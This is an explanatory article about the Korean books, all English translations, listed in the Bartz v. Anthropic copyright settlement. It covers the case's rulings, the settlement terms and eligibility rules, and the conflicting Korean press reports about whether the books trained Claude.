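# Korean authors' books on the Anthropic copyright settlement list

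## The October 2026 reports and the lawsuit behind them

In October 2026 the Literature Translation Institute of Korea (LTI Korea), a public body that supports Korean literature abroad, announced that books by Korean writers qualify for payment in a US copyright settlement. It counted at least 21, all in English translation, by writers including Hwang Sok-yong and Han Kang, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2024. The settlement ended *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over books that Anthropic, the American company behind the AI chatbot Claude, had downloaded from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. The money goes to owners of rights in the 482,460 books on the Works List, a closed register that determines which titles qualify.

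LTI Korea notified the authors it had identified. Hwang (2026) reports in *Were Korean authors' books used to train Claude?* that LTI Korea also promised to work with copyright organisations to get them fair compensation, and to support legal action if necessary.

### How the news came out

Anyone could search the Works List online by the end of 2025. *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, published at that time by the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, advised authors and publishers outside the United States to look themselves up. The mid-October 2026 reports added a count of the Korean names on the list.

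The first count seems to have come from the Seoul Economic Daily, around 16 October. The newspaper found at least 15 works by Korean authors, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic downloaded pirated Han Kang novels, Seoul* (2026), a summary dated 17 October. A day later, the news agency Newsis reported LTI Korea's figure of 21 and its offer of help. That report, *美 AI업체 한국어책 대량 구입 시도, 왜?* by 조 (2026), was mainly about foreign companies trying to buy Korean-language books in bulk. Coverage since then has reported the two stories together.

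On 19 October, the business daily Edaily (이데일리) stated as fact in *앤트로픽, 韓도서 21종 무단 활용에…번역원 “피해 작가들 적극 지원”* (2026) that Anthropic had used the books to train Claude. Hwang's Korea Herald article of 21 October posed the same claim as a question in its headline. The same day, EconoTimes, in *Korean Authors' Books Appear on Anthropic Copyright Settlement List* (2026), credited the Korea Herald and the Yonhap news agency with the finding and cautioned that a book's presence on the list does not establish that it was used to train Claude. In the Korea Times on 22 October, Lee (2026), in *Publishers seek safeguards over suspected AI book-buying spree*, dated LTI Korea's announcement to the previous week, which means between 12 and 18 October.

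Anthropic settled the case, but a South Korean who followed the story that week could have come away believing that a US court had ordered the company to pay or that it was still fighting the lawsuit. These errors matter to an author deciding what to do about a notice from LTI Korea.

LTI Korea had good reason to check the list. It operates under the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, gives grants for translation and publication, and trains literary translators. The profile printed with its *Interviews and Poetry Readings with Korean Poets* gives March 2001 as its founding date, but Jung's *LTI Korea chief bets on human translators despite rapid AI development* (2026) reports that its president, Chon Soo-young, spoke at its 30th anniversary event in May 2026. By the institute's own count, translations it supported between 2021 and 2025 had sold about 3.58 million copies abroad, as 이데일리's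 *K문학, 해외 판매 358만부 '역대 최대'…한강 '작별하지 않는다' 1위* (2026) reported in July. But the settlement money belongs to the people and companies that own rights in each book, and paying for a translation does not make an institution an owner. LTI Korea can inform and assist authors, but it has no role in the lawsuit.

### The complaint of 2024

Three American writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco in August 2024. They accused the company of copying their books without permission to train the models behind Claude. At first, the suit challenged the practice of training AI on copyrighted books, however a company had obtained them.

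Much of the later argument was about where Anthropic got its copies. Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) are pirate libraries, online collections that give away digital copies of books without the rights owners' consent. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from such sources. It separately bought and scanned millions of printed books.

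The three writers brought a class action, which Copyright Alliance's *Top 5 Things You Need to Know* describes as a suit by one or more named plaintiffs on behalf of a larger group with similar claims. The group is called the class, and a person or company can be a member without hiring a lawyer or even hearing of the case. A court-approved settlement binds every member who did not opt out in time, so a novelist in Seoul can be part of a lawsuit in California without having done anything to join it.

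Specialised law firms usually pay the costs of a class action and recover them from the proceeds. Rightsholders sue as a group because a claim over one book would rarely recover enough to cover its legal costs.

The three writers first proposed a class quite different from the one that eventually shared in the settlement. According to the summary of the complaint in *Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Over Anthropic's Allegedly Illegal Use*, the proposed class consisted of owners of registered books that Anthropic had used in the training, research or development of large language models such as Claude. Under that definition, a place in the class would have implied that Anthropic had used the owner's book for one of those purposes.

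### The ruling of 23 June 2025

Anthropic's defence was fair use, a rule of US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges decide each case by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. A use is more likely to qualify if it is what courts call transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original.

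On 23 June 2025, before any trial, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, calling it "quintessentially transformative". Scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because the company had replaced a paper copy it owned with a digital one. But he ruled that keeping pirated copies in a permanent "central library" was not fair use, and that the purpose of training did not excuse it. As Reuters recounted in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), Anthropic had stored more than seven million pirated copies there and would not necessarily use them all for training.

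Each side has since cited the part of this ruling that supports its position. Aparna Sridhar, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, told Reuters in July 2026 that training on books is fair use and that this "remains the law today". In South Korea, the magazine Bizhankook described the part about scanning as a precedent that would weigh on the domestic book market. Both claims are rather strong, because a ruling by a single US trial judge does not bind other US judges or South Korean courts, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling.

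In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit over similar downloading by Facebook's owner, another judge took a different view of pirated copies from Alsup's. He treated the downloads as an integral part of training, which he held to be fair use. On that reasoning, Anthropic might have owed the authors nothing, so the plaintiffs had reason to worry about keeping their win on the pirate library.

### From a class to a settlement

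In July 2025 Alsup certified a class, allowing the three writers to represent a defined group. He wrote the definition himself. According to the Authors Alliance, a US authors' group cited by Wolters Kluwer, neither side had asked for it in that form. The class covered owners of the exclusive right to reproduce any book in the versions of LibGen or PiLiMi that Anthropic had downloaded, provided the book met certain conditions, chiefly timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Use in training was no longer part of the definition. Nationality was not a condition, so a Korean author whose English translation qualified was treated the same as an American.

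Certification raised the damages Anthropic could face. US copyright law lets a court award statutory damages, which are set per work within legal limits and require no proof of actual loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. For the 482,460 books that ended up on the Works List, the total would be about $360 million at the lowest figure and about $72 billion at the highest. A jury was unlikely to award the maximum, but a company cannot easily plan for that possibility. Wolters Kluwer gives this as the reason Anthropic settled even though it had won the argument about training.

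The authors could also have lost a great deal. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the certification, and both sides had already filed their arguments. A reversal would have left most owners to sue individually or not at all.

The parties agreed on settlement terms in late August 2025, ahead of a December trial over the pirated books. The plaintiffs' lawyers announced the terms in September in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two pirate libraries, along with any copies made from them. A class settlement needs a judge's approval because a few people negotiate away the rights of many others, and Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. The settlement administrator, JND Legal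 Administration, could then begin writing to class members and collecting claims.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a negotiated settlement, not under a court order. 조 reported that a US court had found infringement and ruled that the company must pay that sum, which confuses the ruling with the settlement. Alsup did reject the fair use defence for the pirated library, but he left the amount owed to a trial that never took place. The distinction affects what can be concluded from the payment because, as EconoTimes pointed out, neither side conceded in the agreement whether Anthropic had acted lawfully in downloading the listed books or in training on them. *AI 학습 자료와 저작권 논란* (천, 2026), a column in the Busan Ilbo of 24 October, correctly describes an agreement followed by a court's final approval in July.

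### The objections and final approval

After Alsup took inactive status, the case was randomly assigned to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín (AI Law Wiki, *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*, 2026). She held a hearing on 14 May 2026 and gave final approval on 20 July (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed books, or 91.3 percent. Only 350 valid opt-outs had arrived on time, covering 1,802 books. Claims rates in class actions often stay below 10 percent, and the judge counted the unusually high participation in the settlement's favour.

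Fifty-four objections or comments reached her. She overruled all the objections.

Some authors thought the sum was too small because the law allows up to $150,000 per work. Martínez-Olguín replied that these complaints were "not grounded in a realistic assessment" of what a trial might bring. The class might have lost at trial and received nothing, whereas the settlement offered about $3,000 per book before costs, four times the usual statutory minimum.

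A larger group objected to the Works List. At the hearing, one class member complained that the list treated each registration number as a single work, even when it covered several books, as Courthouse News Service reported in *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026). Others, including the Italian publishers Newton Compton and TEA, had written to the court because their books were not on the list. The judge answered that only listed works are in the class, and that people outside a class have no standing to object to its settlement. Owners of unlisted books got no money, but they gave up no rights. Authors Alliance, in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), still judged that these outsiders had raised the most substantial objections, and the judge never had to decide whether the conditions that excluded them were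 fair to them.

There were also complaints that word of the settlement had not reached people properly. According to the District Court, JND sent notices to 594,945 potential class members, and those that were not returned as undeliverable went to owners connected with 99.5 percent of the listed books. But a book counts as reached even if only its publisher got a notice. In late 2025 JND had contact details for 97 percent of the publishers on the list and 66 percent of the authors. The newspapers and magazines that Martínez-Olguín named as having carried announcements were American or Canadian, and the settlement website is in English and French. This does not prove that Korean authors went uninformed, but it helps explain how a list that had been public for about a year could still be news in Seoul.

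Other objections concerned what Claude had written, or might write, based on the books. Martínez-Olguín dismissed these because the settlement does not release such claims. Class members gave up claims over past downloading and copying, but kept claims over the output of AI models and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

The critics got much of what they wanted on legal fees. The judge awarded the lawyers about $101.5 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. She also cut the payment for each of the three class representatives from the requested $50,000 to $15,000.

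### After the judgment

The order of 20 July came with a final judgment, which closed the case in the trial court. Lee's statement three months later that Anthropic "faces" the class action was therefore out of date.

*Anthropic Settlement Update* (Writer Beware, 2026) recorded three notices of appeal in August. Law firms left out of the fee award filed two of them, over how the lawyers are paid. The third came from a class member whose objection had failed. She disputed the fees, the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books, so hers was the only appeal aimed at the settlement itself. The court told her to refile it in the proper form. Separately, about 100 authors and publishers who had opted out of the settlement are suing Anthropic in new cases, which don't include owners who stayed in the class.

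The administrator prepared to make payments despite the appeals. In November 2026 the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the week of 23 November as the expected date for a first round of payments, limited to books whose owners agreed on how to divide the money. Owners had until 9 February 2026 to opt out and until 30 March to submit a claim. LTI Korea notified the Korean authors more than six months after the claim deadline.

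## The 21 books and their authors

LTI Korea's 21 books are about one in every 23,000 books on the Works List. Ten of the titles are certain. Hwang, citing LTI Korea, names most of them and their translators, and 조 adds *Black Flower*, *The Guest* and two of Han Kang's three books. The table gives the publisher and year of each book's first US edition, but Anthropic may have downloaded a later printing or a British edition.

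| Author | English title | Korean title | Translator | US publisher | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han Kang | *The Vegetarian* | 채식주의자 | Deborah Smith | Hogarth | 2016 |
| Han Kang | *Human Acts* | 소년이 온다 | Deborah Smith | Hogarth | 2017 |
| Han Kang | *The White Book* | 흰 | Deborah Smith | Hogarth | 2019 |
| Hwang Sok-yong | *The Guest* | 손님 | Kyung-Ja Chun and Maya West | Seven Stories Press | 2005 |
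| Hwang Sun-mi | *The Hen Who Dreamed She Could Fly* | 마당을 나온 암탉 | Chi-Young Kim | Penguin Books | 2013 |
| Kim Ae-ran | *My Brilliant Life* | 두근두근 내 인생 | Chi-Young Kim | Forge Books | 2021 |
| Kim Soom | *One Left* | 한 명 | Bruce Fulton and Ju-Chan Fulton | University of Washington Press | 2020 |
| Kim Young-ha | *Black Flower* | 검은 꽃 | Charles La Shure | Houghton Mifflin Harcourt | 2012 |
| Kim Young-ha | *Diary of a Murderer* | 살인자의 기억법 | Krys Lee | Mariner Books | 2019 |
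| Kim Young-ha | two more books | unconfirmed | | | |
| Shin Kyung-sook | *Please Look After Mom* | 엄마를 부탁해 | Chi-Young Kim | Knopf | 2011 |
| Shin Kyung-sook | two more books | unconfirmed | | | |
| Other authors | at least seven books | unconfirmed | | | |

Hwang also credits Bonnie Oh as a translator of *One Left*, but she wrote the foreword.

Only a few books could be the missing titles by Kim Young-ha and Shin. Kim had three other novels out in the United States before Anthropic's downloads: *I Have the Right to Destroy Myself*, *Your Republic Is Calling You* and *I Hear Your Voice*. Two of those are probably on the list. Shin's two are probably among *I'll Be Right There*, *The Girl Who Wrote Loneliness* and *The Court Dancer*, though one could be *Violets*, which came out in 2022, the year of the later downloads.

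### What the books have in common

All ten are fiction, if *The White Book*, a sequence of short meditations on white things, counts as a novel. The Korean originals date from 2000 to 2016 and the US editions from 2005 to 2021, so the books are contemporary and reached American readers fairly quickly.

Several of the books deal with dark episodes in modern Korean history. *Human Acts* is about a boy killed by soldiers crushing the Gwangju pro-democracy uprising of May 1980. *The Guest* is about a massacre during the Korean War, and *One Left* imagines the last survivors of the Japanese army's sexual slavery. *Black Flower* follows Koreans who sailed to Mexico in 1905 and became indentured plantation workers. Others tell more personal stories. In *Please Look After Mom*, a family searches for a mother who vanished at a Seoul subway station, and the teenage narrator of *My Brilliant Life* has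 a disease that ages him prematurely. *The Hen Who Dreamed She Could Fly* is a fable that many Koreans first read as children.

Large New York publishers brought out eight of the ten books. Hogarth, Knopf and Penguin Books belong to Penguin Random House, Forge belongs to Macmillan, and HarperCollins bought Houghton Mifflin Harcourt's trade list, including Mariner, in 2021. An independent press published *The Guest*, and a university press published *One Left*, the only one of the ten that is certainly on the Works List. Korean literature in English usually comes from a wider range of publishers. Among the first ten entries in the University of Michigan's *The booklist*, a selection of Korean books in translation, four have British or Australian publishers and several others come from small or university presses. The conditions for getting onto the Works List favour books from big American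 houses, which explains part of the difference.

The work of two translators dominates. Deborah Smith and Chi-Young Kim translated three of the confirmed titles each.

Smith's translation of *The Vegetarian* won the International Booker Prize in 2016, the first year the prize went to a single book and the £50,000 was split equally between author and translator. Smith was 29 when the novel reached the shortlist and had taught herself Korean in her spare time, according to the British magazine Prospect. *The White Book* was shortlisted for the same prize two years later, and *Please Look After Mom* won the Man Asian Literary Prize for 2011. Most of the confirmed titles never won a major translation prize, and merit was not a criterion for inclusion on the Works List.

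Some of the books are also very popular in South Korea. Public libraries there lent *Human Acts* 60,504 times in 2025, more than any other book, and *The Vegetarian* ranked second, according to The Star's *Han Kang's 'Human Acts' most-borrowed book at Korean public libraries in 2025* (2026). However, those readers mostly borrowed the Korean originals.

### Why the counts disagree

Four different tallies appeared in October. The Seoul Economic Daily found at least 15 works, according to Entangled Text's summary. LTI Korea found at least 21. 조's report for Newsis attributed the 21 books to 20 authors. *노벨상 한강 작가 책도 무단 학습하더니* (마, 2026), published on the trade site AI Post on 26 October, counted at least 22 titles by 15 authors. It also named Park Wan-suh, a celebrated novelist who died in 2011, but gave no title for her and no source for the count.

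The figure of 20 authors is almost certainly wrong. Kim Young-ha has four of the 21 books, and Shin and Han have three each. Even if a different person wrote each of the remaining 11, there would be only 14 authors. The total could reach 20 only if some books had several authors. Four of the 11 are the novels by Hwang Sok-yong, Hwang Sun-mi, Kim Ae-ran and Kim Soom, so the other seven would need 13 authors between them. A miscount seems more likely, although a single anthology could account for the extra authors, and publishers have released many Korean anthologies in English.

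Somebody may have counted translators or other contributors as authors. The Works List takes some author names from US registration records, which can include anyone who wrote part of the text. This might also be why a foreword writer is listed as a translator of *One Left*, although this is a guess.

AI Post's figures of 22 books and 15 authors are consistent, but only if every author outside the top three has one book. LTI Korea's 21 books would then have 14 authors, and the two counts would differ by one writer with one book. But the AI Post article is a weak source on its own. It says Anthropic downloaded about four million pirated books, while the court put the number at more than seven million.

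The number 15 may also help explain the earliest count, if 15 authors were misreported as 15 works between the newspaper's research and the summary. Or the newspaper may have found fewer books because it searched for fewer names.

LTI Korea's figure is only a minimum, but it remains the best available. LTI Korea keeps a catalogue of Korean literature in translation, and 이데일리 and Hwang both reported the same number of titles.

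### Searching the list for a Korean name

The Works List has no column for nationality or original language, so nobody can filter it for Korean books. A searcher has to try specific authors, titles, publishers or ISBNs (numbers that each identify one edition of a book). Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* recommends entering the full name of one author at a time.

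A Korean writer's full name is often unclear in English. Korean puts the family name first, and many English-language publishers reverse the order. Hwang writes Shin Kyung-sook, while World Literature Today's *Anton Hur* has Kyung-Sook Shin, and the Michigan booklist has Kim Soom as Soom Kim. Spelling also varies, because there are several systems for writing Korean in the Latin alphabet and many authors follow none of them. Park Wan-suh, for example, also appears as Pak Wan-so and Park Wan-seo. Searching by family name alone would not help much, since about a fifth of South Koreans are called Kim.

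A search for *My Brilliant Life* can go wrong in several ways. In LTI Korea's *Translated Books*, the entry for the 2021 hardcover gives the author as both Ae-ran Kim and Kim Ae-ran. LTI Korea's entry for the 2022 paperback, *My Brilliant Life*, has a different ISBN and records another English title for the Korean original, *My Palpitating Life*. Someone who searched for that title, or for the ISBN of an edition other than the one Anthropic downloaded, could easily conclude that the book was not on the list.

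The list partly protects against this by showing two sets of names and titles for each book, one from the US Copyright Office and one mainly from book-trade databases. The two sometimes differ, so a spelling that fails to match one may match the other. The instructions also suggest dropping an initial "The" when a title doesn't come up, which applies to four of the ten confirmed books.

A missed spelling makes the count too low, and it is harder to think of mistakes that would make it too high. The count also depends on how "Korean book" is defined. All 21 are translations, so the total leaves out books Koreans wrote in English, such as those by the economist Ha-Joon Chang.

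This matters for any author LTI Korea overlooked, who may still be owed money. The safest way to check is to search under every version of the author's name, and then under each English title.

### Well-known books outside the confirmed titles

Some famous translations came out too late to be among the files that Anthropic downloaded in 2021 and 2022. Han Kang's *We Do Not Part*, the third most borrowed book in South Korean libraries in 2025, came out in English that year, according to one of its translators, Morris, in *Translations*. Shin's *I Went to See My Father* and Han's *Greek Lessons* came out in English in 2023.

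An older book's publication date does not show whether it is on the list. Bora Chung's *Cursed Bunny* and Sang Young Park's *Love in the Big City*, two of the best-known Korean titles of recent years, both reached the International Booker lists in 2022, according to The Booker Prizes' *Anton Hur is an author and International Booker Prize-shortlisted translator*. Both were available in English by the end of 2021, early enough for the pirate libraries to have had copies. You-jeong Jeong's thriller *Seven Years of Darkness*, which Penguin published in 2020, is another plausible candidate. Any of the three could be among the seven or more unconfirmed titles by other authors, but only a search of the Works List would confirm it. A book missing from the list may still have been among the pirated files, because Anthropic downloaded many books that did not meet the conditions for payment.

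### What authors and translators have said

Deborah Smith, whose translations of Han Kang account for three of the listed books, spoke about AI shortly before the news broke, at a colloquium in Incheon on 8 October with two other translators, Anton Hur and Choi Mi-kyung. The speakers argued that literary translation depends on human judgement and that AI cannot replace it, according to Lee's (2026) Korea Times report, *Korean literature needs translator autonomy to reach global readers*. Their remarks concerned machines doing translators' work, not companies copying finished translations, and were not a response to the settlement.

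They mainly wanted translators to help choose which Korean books to translate and to be able to apply for financial support themselves. LTI Korea began to favour applications from publishers in 2014 and closed its last separate grants for translators in 2022. Hur said funding for sample translations helps translators pitch books to foreign publishers.

마's article makes it seem that listed authors have gone much further, describing writers of Nobel stature as denouncing Anthropic and taking it to court. However, it quotes no Korean author, and the new lawsuit it reports concerns Elvis Presley's songs. Han Kang did not bring *Bartz v. Anthropic* and is at most a class member.

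## How a book came to be on the list

No author or publisher applied for a place on the Works List. Lawyers for the three writers compiled it in the summer of 2025 by comparing the files Anthropic had downloaded with the records of the book trade and the US Copyright Office. To qualify, a book had to meet four conditions:

1. Anthropic had downloaded it from LibGen or PiLiMi.
2. It had an ISBN or an ASIN, the number that Amazon assigns to each item it sells.
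3. It had a US copyright registration dated no more than five years after publication.
4. That registration came before the download, or within three months of publication.

Judge Alsup set these conditions on 17 July 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). The settlement kept them, but it does not cover a book the lawyers missed, even if the book met all four. An author whose book is listed does not have to prove when the publisher registered it. According to the court's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, both sides agree that every listed book qualifies.

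### The dates of the downloads

Publishers and authors' groups have given slightly different dates for the downloads. UC Press told its authors that Anthropic took nothing from LibGen after June 2021 or from PiLiMi after July 2022. Hachette Book Group's *Anthropic Settlement Claims Process FAQs* put the downloads between July 2021 and August 2022, and Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* dated the last one to 10 August 2022.

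Alsup's two main rulings, the *Order on Fair Use* and the class certification order, support the earlier months. In both, he found that Anthropic copied at least five million files from LibGen in June 2021 and at least two million from PiLiMi in July 2022. The notice to class members gives July 2021 as the latest month for LibGen and dates the PiLiMi files to August 2022. Copying millions of files can take weeks, so the rulings may give the start of each download and the notice the end, but this is a guess.

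The difference rarely affects whether a book qualifies, because the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) sets 10 August 2022 as the download date for every book. This helped some owners. Suppose a publisher brought out a translation in March 2021 and registered it in January 2022, and Anthropic copied it from LibGen in June 2021. The registration was too late under Alsup's original definition, but it beat the agreement's date by about seven months.

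The Association of American Publishers advised that no work published or registered after July 2022 could qualify. That is slightly too strict, because a book published in June 2022 and registered that August meets the three-month rule.

Anthropic used BitTorrent, a system for copying files from the computers of many other users, for the 2021 download. PiLiMi was a copy of Z-Library, which had grown out of LibGen, so PiLiMi and LibGen had many books in common. Anthropic's engineers compared their LibGen files with the roughly seven million in PiLiMi, then downloaded only the two million they did not already have.

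Authors cannot check this by looking at LibGen today. Many have used The Atlantic's search tool, but the magazine built it from LibGen's records in 2025, and users had added many books since 2021. A Korean novel that appears in the tool may have been added to LibGen years after Anthropic made its copies.

In early 2021, Anthropic downloaded another pirated collection, Books3, which had 196,640 files. Alsup refused to certify a class for it because the files came with little information beyond their names, some of which were as vague as "math". He also refused to certify one for the books Anthropic had bought and scanned. A translation that Anthropic had only from Books3 or from a scanned copy is therefore not on the list.

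### What US registration does

An author has US copyright in a book from the moment of writing, even without registering it. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires the US to protect Korean books without paperwork. But registration gives an owner advantages in court, and two of these explain the dates in the class definition.

The five-year limit comes from section 410(c) of the US Copyright Act. If an owner registers a book within five years of first publication, a court presumes that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the registration certificate are true, including the names of the author and the owner. A defendant can still challenge this presumption, but has to produce evidence. The owner of a single book could do without the presumption and bring contracts and drafts to court instead. In a trial over hundreds of thousands of books, nobody could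 have checked such papers for each one, and the certificates allowed Alsup to treat validity as provable in the same way for every book.

The other date determines what an owner can recover. Under section 412, an owner can claim statutory damages only if the registration came before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. The three-month grace period covers new books that are pirated before their owners register them. An owner who misses both deadlines can still sue for actual damages, but has to prove a loss or the infringer's gain. For one pirated copy of a novel, the loss might be no more than the price of the book.

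The table applies these rules to some invented dates, assuming that Anthropic downloaded each book.

| First published | Registered | Qualifies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2016 | 1 May 2016 | Yes | Within three months of publication |
| 1 March 2016 | 1 March 2019 | Yes | Within five years and before the download date |
| 1 March 2016 | 1 June 2021 | No | More than five years after publication |
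| 1 March 2021 | 1 March 2023 | No | After the download date and the three months |
| 1 July 2022 | 15 September 2022 | Yes | After the download date, but within three months |

Writer Beware points out that authors can still register their books themselves, but registering now will not make a book eligible for this settlement because the cutoff passed in 2022.

What the publisher registered also matters. An anthology's registration usually covers only the selection and arrangement of the pieces, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), a Q&A from the Authors Guild, the US writers' organisation. A Korean short story can therefore appear in a listed anthology without being a listed work itself.

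### From seven million files to 482,460 works

By the court notice's estimate, about three million of the seven million downloaded files were duplicates, leaving about four million distinct works. About 2.5 million of those were in languages other than English, and most had no US registration. Many of the 1.5 million works in English also lacked a registration or had one with the wrong date. Other files were empty, damaged or incomplete.

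The final list includes about 12 percent of the distinct works. If nearly all the listed books are in English, as seems likely, about a third of the English-language works qualified. So the registration requirement excluded many English-language books as well as most of those in other languages.

*Declaration of Court Appointed Class Counsel Rachel Geman and Justin A. Nelson* (2025) describes how the lawyers' team found these books without reading seven million files. A program first searched the text of each file for an ISBN, which publishers usually print near the front of a book. The team could use the ISBN to find the book's details in the database of Bowker, the company that issues ISBNs in the United States, and then use those details to look for a registration at the Copyright Office. If a file contained no ISBN, the program searched Bowker for the title and author that users of the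 pirate library had entered.

The program then checked each match. It counted how often the title appeared in the text, looked for the author's name, and searched for a publication date near a copyright symbol. It also compared the publication and registration dates to apply the five-year limit.

Many of the matched files were duplicate copies of the same book, and removing the duplicates cut the number of records by about half. Only 40 percent of all the files were duplicates. Popular books probably account for the difference, since pirates tend to upload them several times and their publishers are more likely to register them.

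On 1 September 2025, the lawyers gave Anthropic a list of about 465,000 works. Anthropic then had two weeks to propose changes. The final list had about 17,000 more works.

Anthropic had a financial reason to want a long list. The agreement required it to pay an extra $3,000 for each work it added beyond 500,000, but additions below that threshold cost it nothing. Each addition below the threshold protected the company from claims over another book and slightly reduced the other owners' shares.

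Variant spellings and multiple ISBNs make a Korean book harder to search for, and they also gave the matching program more chances to fail. Geman and Nelson had publishers check samples by hand and used the publishers' corrections to improve the program, but reported no error rate. A few eligible Korean books may well be missing from the list.

### Why the Korean books are English editions

The class definition does not mention language. If Changbi, the South Korean publisher of *The Vegetarian*, had registered the Korean original with the US Copyright Office by 2012 and Anthropic had downloaded it, that edition could have qualified separately from the translation. But Changbi had little reason to register it. A South Korean publisher doesn't need a US registration to sell a book at home or license a translation. Registration mainly strengthens a publisher's position in a US lawsuit, and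 few South Korean publishers would have expected to bring one over a Korean-language edition.

The Authors Guild says foreign editions dropped out because they often lacked ISBNs, registrations or both. For Korean originals, the obstacle was almost certainly registration, because South Korean publishers have used ISBNs since the early 1990s.

Large American publishers routinely register most of their new books, and many contracts require them to. A Korean author who signed with Knopf or Hogarth probably got a US registration without thinking about it. This helps explain why these publishers released most of the confirmed titles. A small press may not have the staff to file the forms, and a British publisher without an American branch has less reason to file them.

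Many American writers learned from the settlement that their publishers, including some large ones, had never registered their books, sometimes despite promising to in the contract. Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what they lost through such failures, according to the Authors Guild's guide *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (updated November 2026). Kim Ae-ran's *My Brilliant Life* came from a Macmillan imprint and is on the list, so its publisher must have registered it on time.

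### The example of *The Vegetarian*

Han Kang's novel came out in South Korea in 2007. Deborah Smith's English translation followed in Britain in January 2015, from Portobello Books, and in the United States in February 2016, from Hogarth. Each of these dates could be the start of the five years:

- Counting from the Korean original, the period ended in 2012.
- Counting from the British edition, it ended in January 2020.
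- Counting from the American edition, it ended in February 2021.

Alsup's original definition counted the period from a work's "publication". The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* changed this to "first publication" but does not explain what that means for a translation. If the work is the novel in any language, it was first published in 2007, and the period ended before an English edition existed.

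The lawyers cannot have used that reading, because *The Vegetarian* is on the list. Five of the ten confirmed titles appeared in English more than five years after the Korean original, and for *The Hen Who Dreamed She Could Fly* the gap was 13 years. If the period had started with the originals, none of the five would have qualified.

US law also supports counting from the translation. It treats a translation as a derivative work, a new work based on an older one, with its own copyright in what the translator added. Smith's English text was first published in 2015, regardless of when Han's Korean text was published.

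It is harder to tell from the list alone whether the British or the American date counts. The British date seems the better answer, since first publication normally means the first anywhere in the world and the American edition was not a new translation. But the choice probably made no difference. A publisher that registers its books routinely would have filed for *The Vegetarian* in 2016, within five years of both editions. If the British edition came first, a 2016 filing would have been too late for the three-month rule, but it would still have qualified because it came six years before the download date.

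The exact dates are in the Copyright Office's public catalogue. The Works List gives a registration number for each book, and the catalogue entry under that number shows when the registration took effect and the date of first publication that the applicant stated.

A British first edition may have made the English translation of Bora Chung's *Cursed Bunny* ineligible for the list. The translation came out in Britain in July 2021 and in the United States in December 2022. If the American publisher registered the book only when it published it, the registration came four months after the download date and more than a year after the first English publication. In that case, *Cursed Bunny* could not be on the list, even if Anthropic had a copy, unless someone else had registered the translation earlier.

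### The dispute over unregistered books

Critics object that the class definition left out most of the people whose books Anthropic took. By the court's estimates, about 3.5 million distinct works are not on the list. Foreign authors lost the most, because American publishers routinely register copyrights and the authors' own countries require nothing similar. The objectors included eight Italian publishers and the British company Watkins Media.

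The court said the conditions followed from what the law allows a class to recover. All the members could claim statutory damages and rely on their certificates as evidence. Alsup also thought this kept the class united. If some members had been limited to actual damages, the two groups might have wanted different things from a trial or a settlement. Judge Martínez-Olguín relied on the same reasoning in 2026.

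This is a good defence of the fourth condition. Without a registration before the download or within the grace period, an owner has no right to statutory damages, and only Congress, not the judge, could change that. The statute treats American and foreign books alike on this point, even if the effect on foreigners is much harsher.

The five-year limit is harder to defend. An owner who registered a book six years after publication, but before Anthropic downloaded it, could still claim statutory damages. The owner loses only the automatic presumption of validity, and the Copyright Act lets the judge decide how much weight to give the registration certificate. Owners of these books had the same valuable claims as owners of the listed ones, but Alsup excluded the books because they would have complicated the trial.

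A subclass for foreign and unregistered books might have been workable. Judges can divide a class into subclasses, and Alsup thought that actual damages could be assessed for many books at once, for example from the prices Anthropic later paid for printed copies. But the lawyers would have needed a way to establish who owned millions of books that had no US records. This would also have taken time, and Alsup was reluctant to keep owners with straightforward claims waiting while the lawyers worked on harder ones.

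Authors in such a subclass might have received little money. If a court had valued each loss at the price of a copy, say $20, all 3.5 million excluded works would have brought in about $70 million, compared with $1.5 billion for the 482,460 on the list. A Korean novelist whose book had no registration would have received $20 before costs, not $3,000. The exclusion was a real loss for authors whose publishers registered a little too late, but the statute itself put most of the others at a greater disadvantage than the exclusion did.

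## Whether a listing shows that a book trained Claude

A book's place on the Works List shows that Anthropic downloaded a pirated copy of it. No public record shows whether Anthropic then used any of the 21 Korean books to train Claude, although some newspapers reported that it did.

### The conflicting reports

이데일리 reported that Anthropic had trained Claude on the books. A week later, AI Post made the same accusation about Han Kang's books in a headline. Hwang did not answer the question in the Korea Herald's headline and reported only that the books were eligible for compensation. EconoTimes, the most cautious of the four, noted that Judge Alsup's 2025 ruling does not mention the Korean titles.

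Some American lawyers have also treated listing and training as the same thing. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit described the class in *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* as owners of books that Anthropic had pirated and "used to train its AI models".

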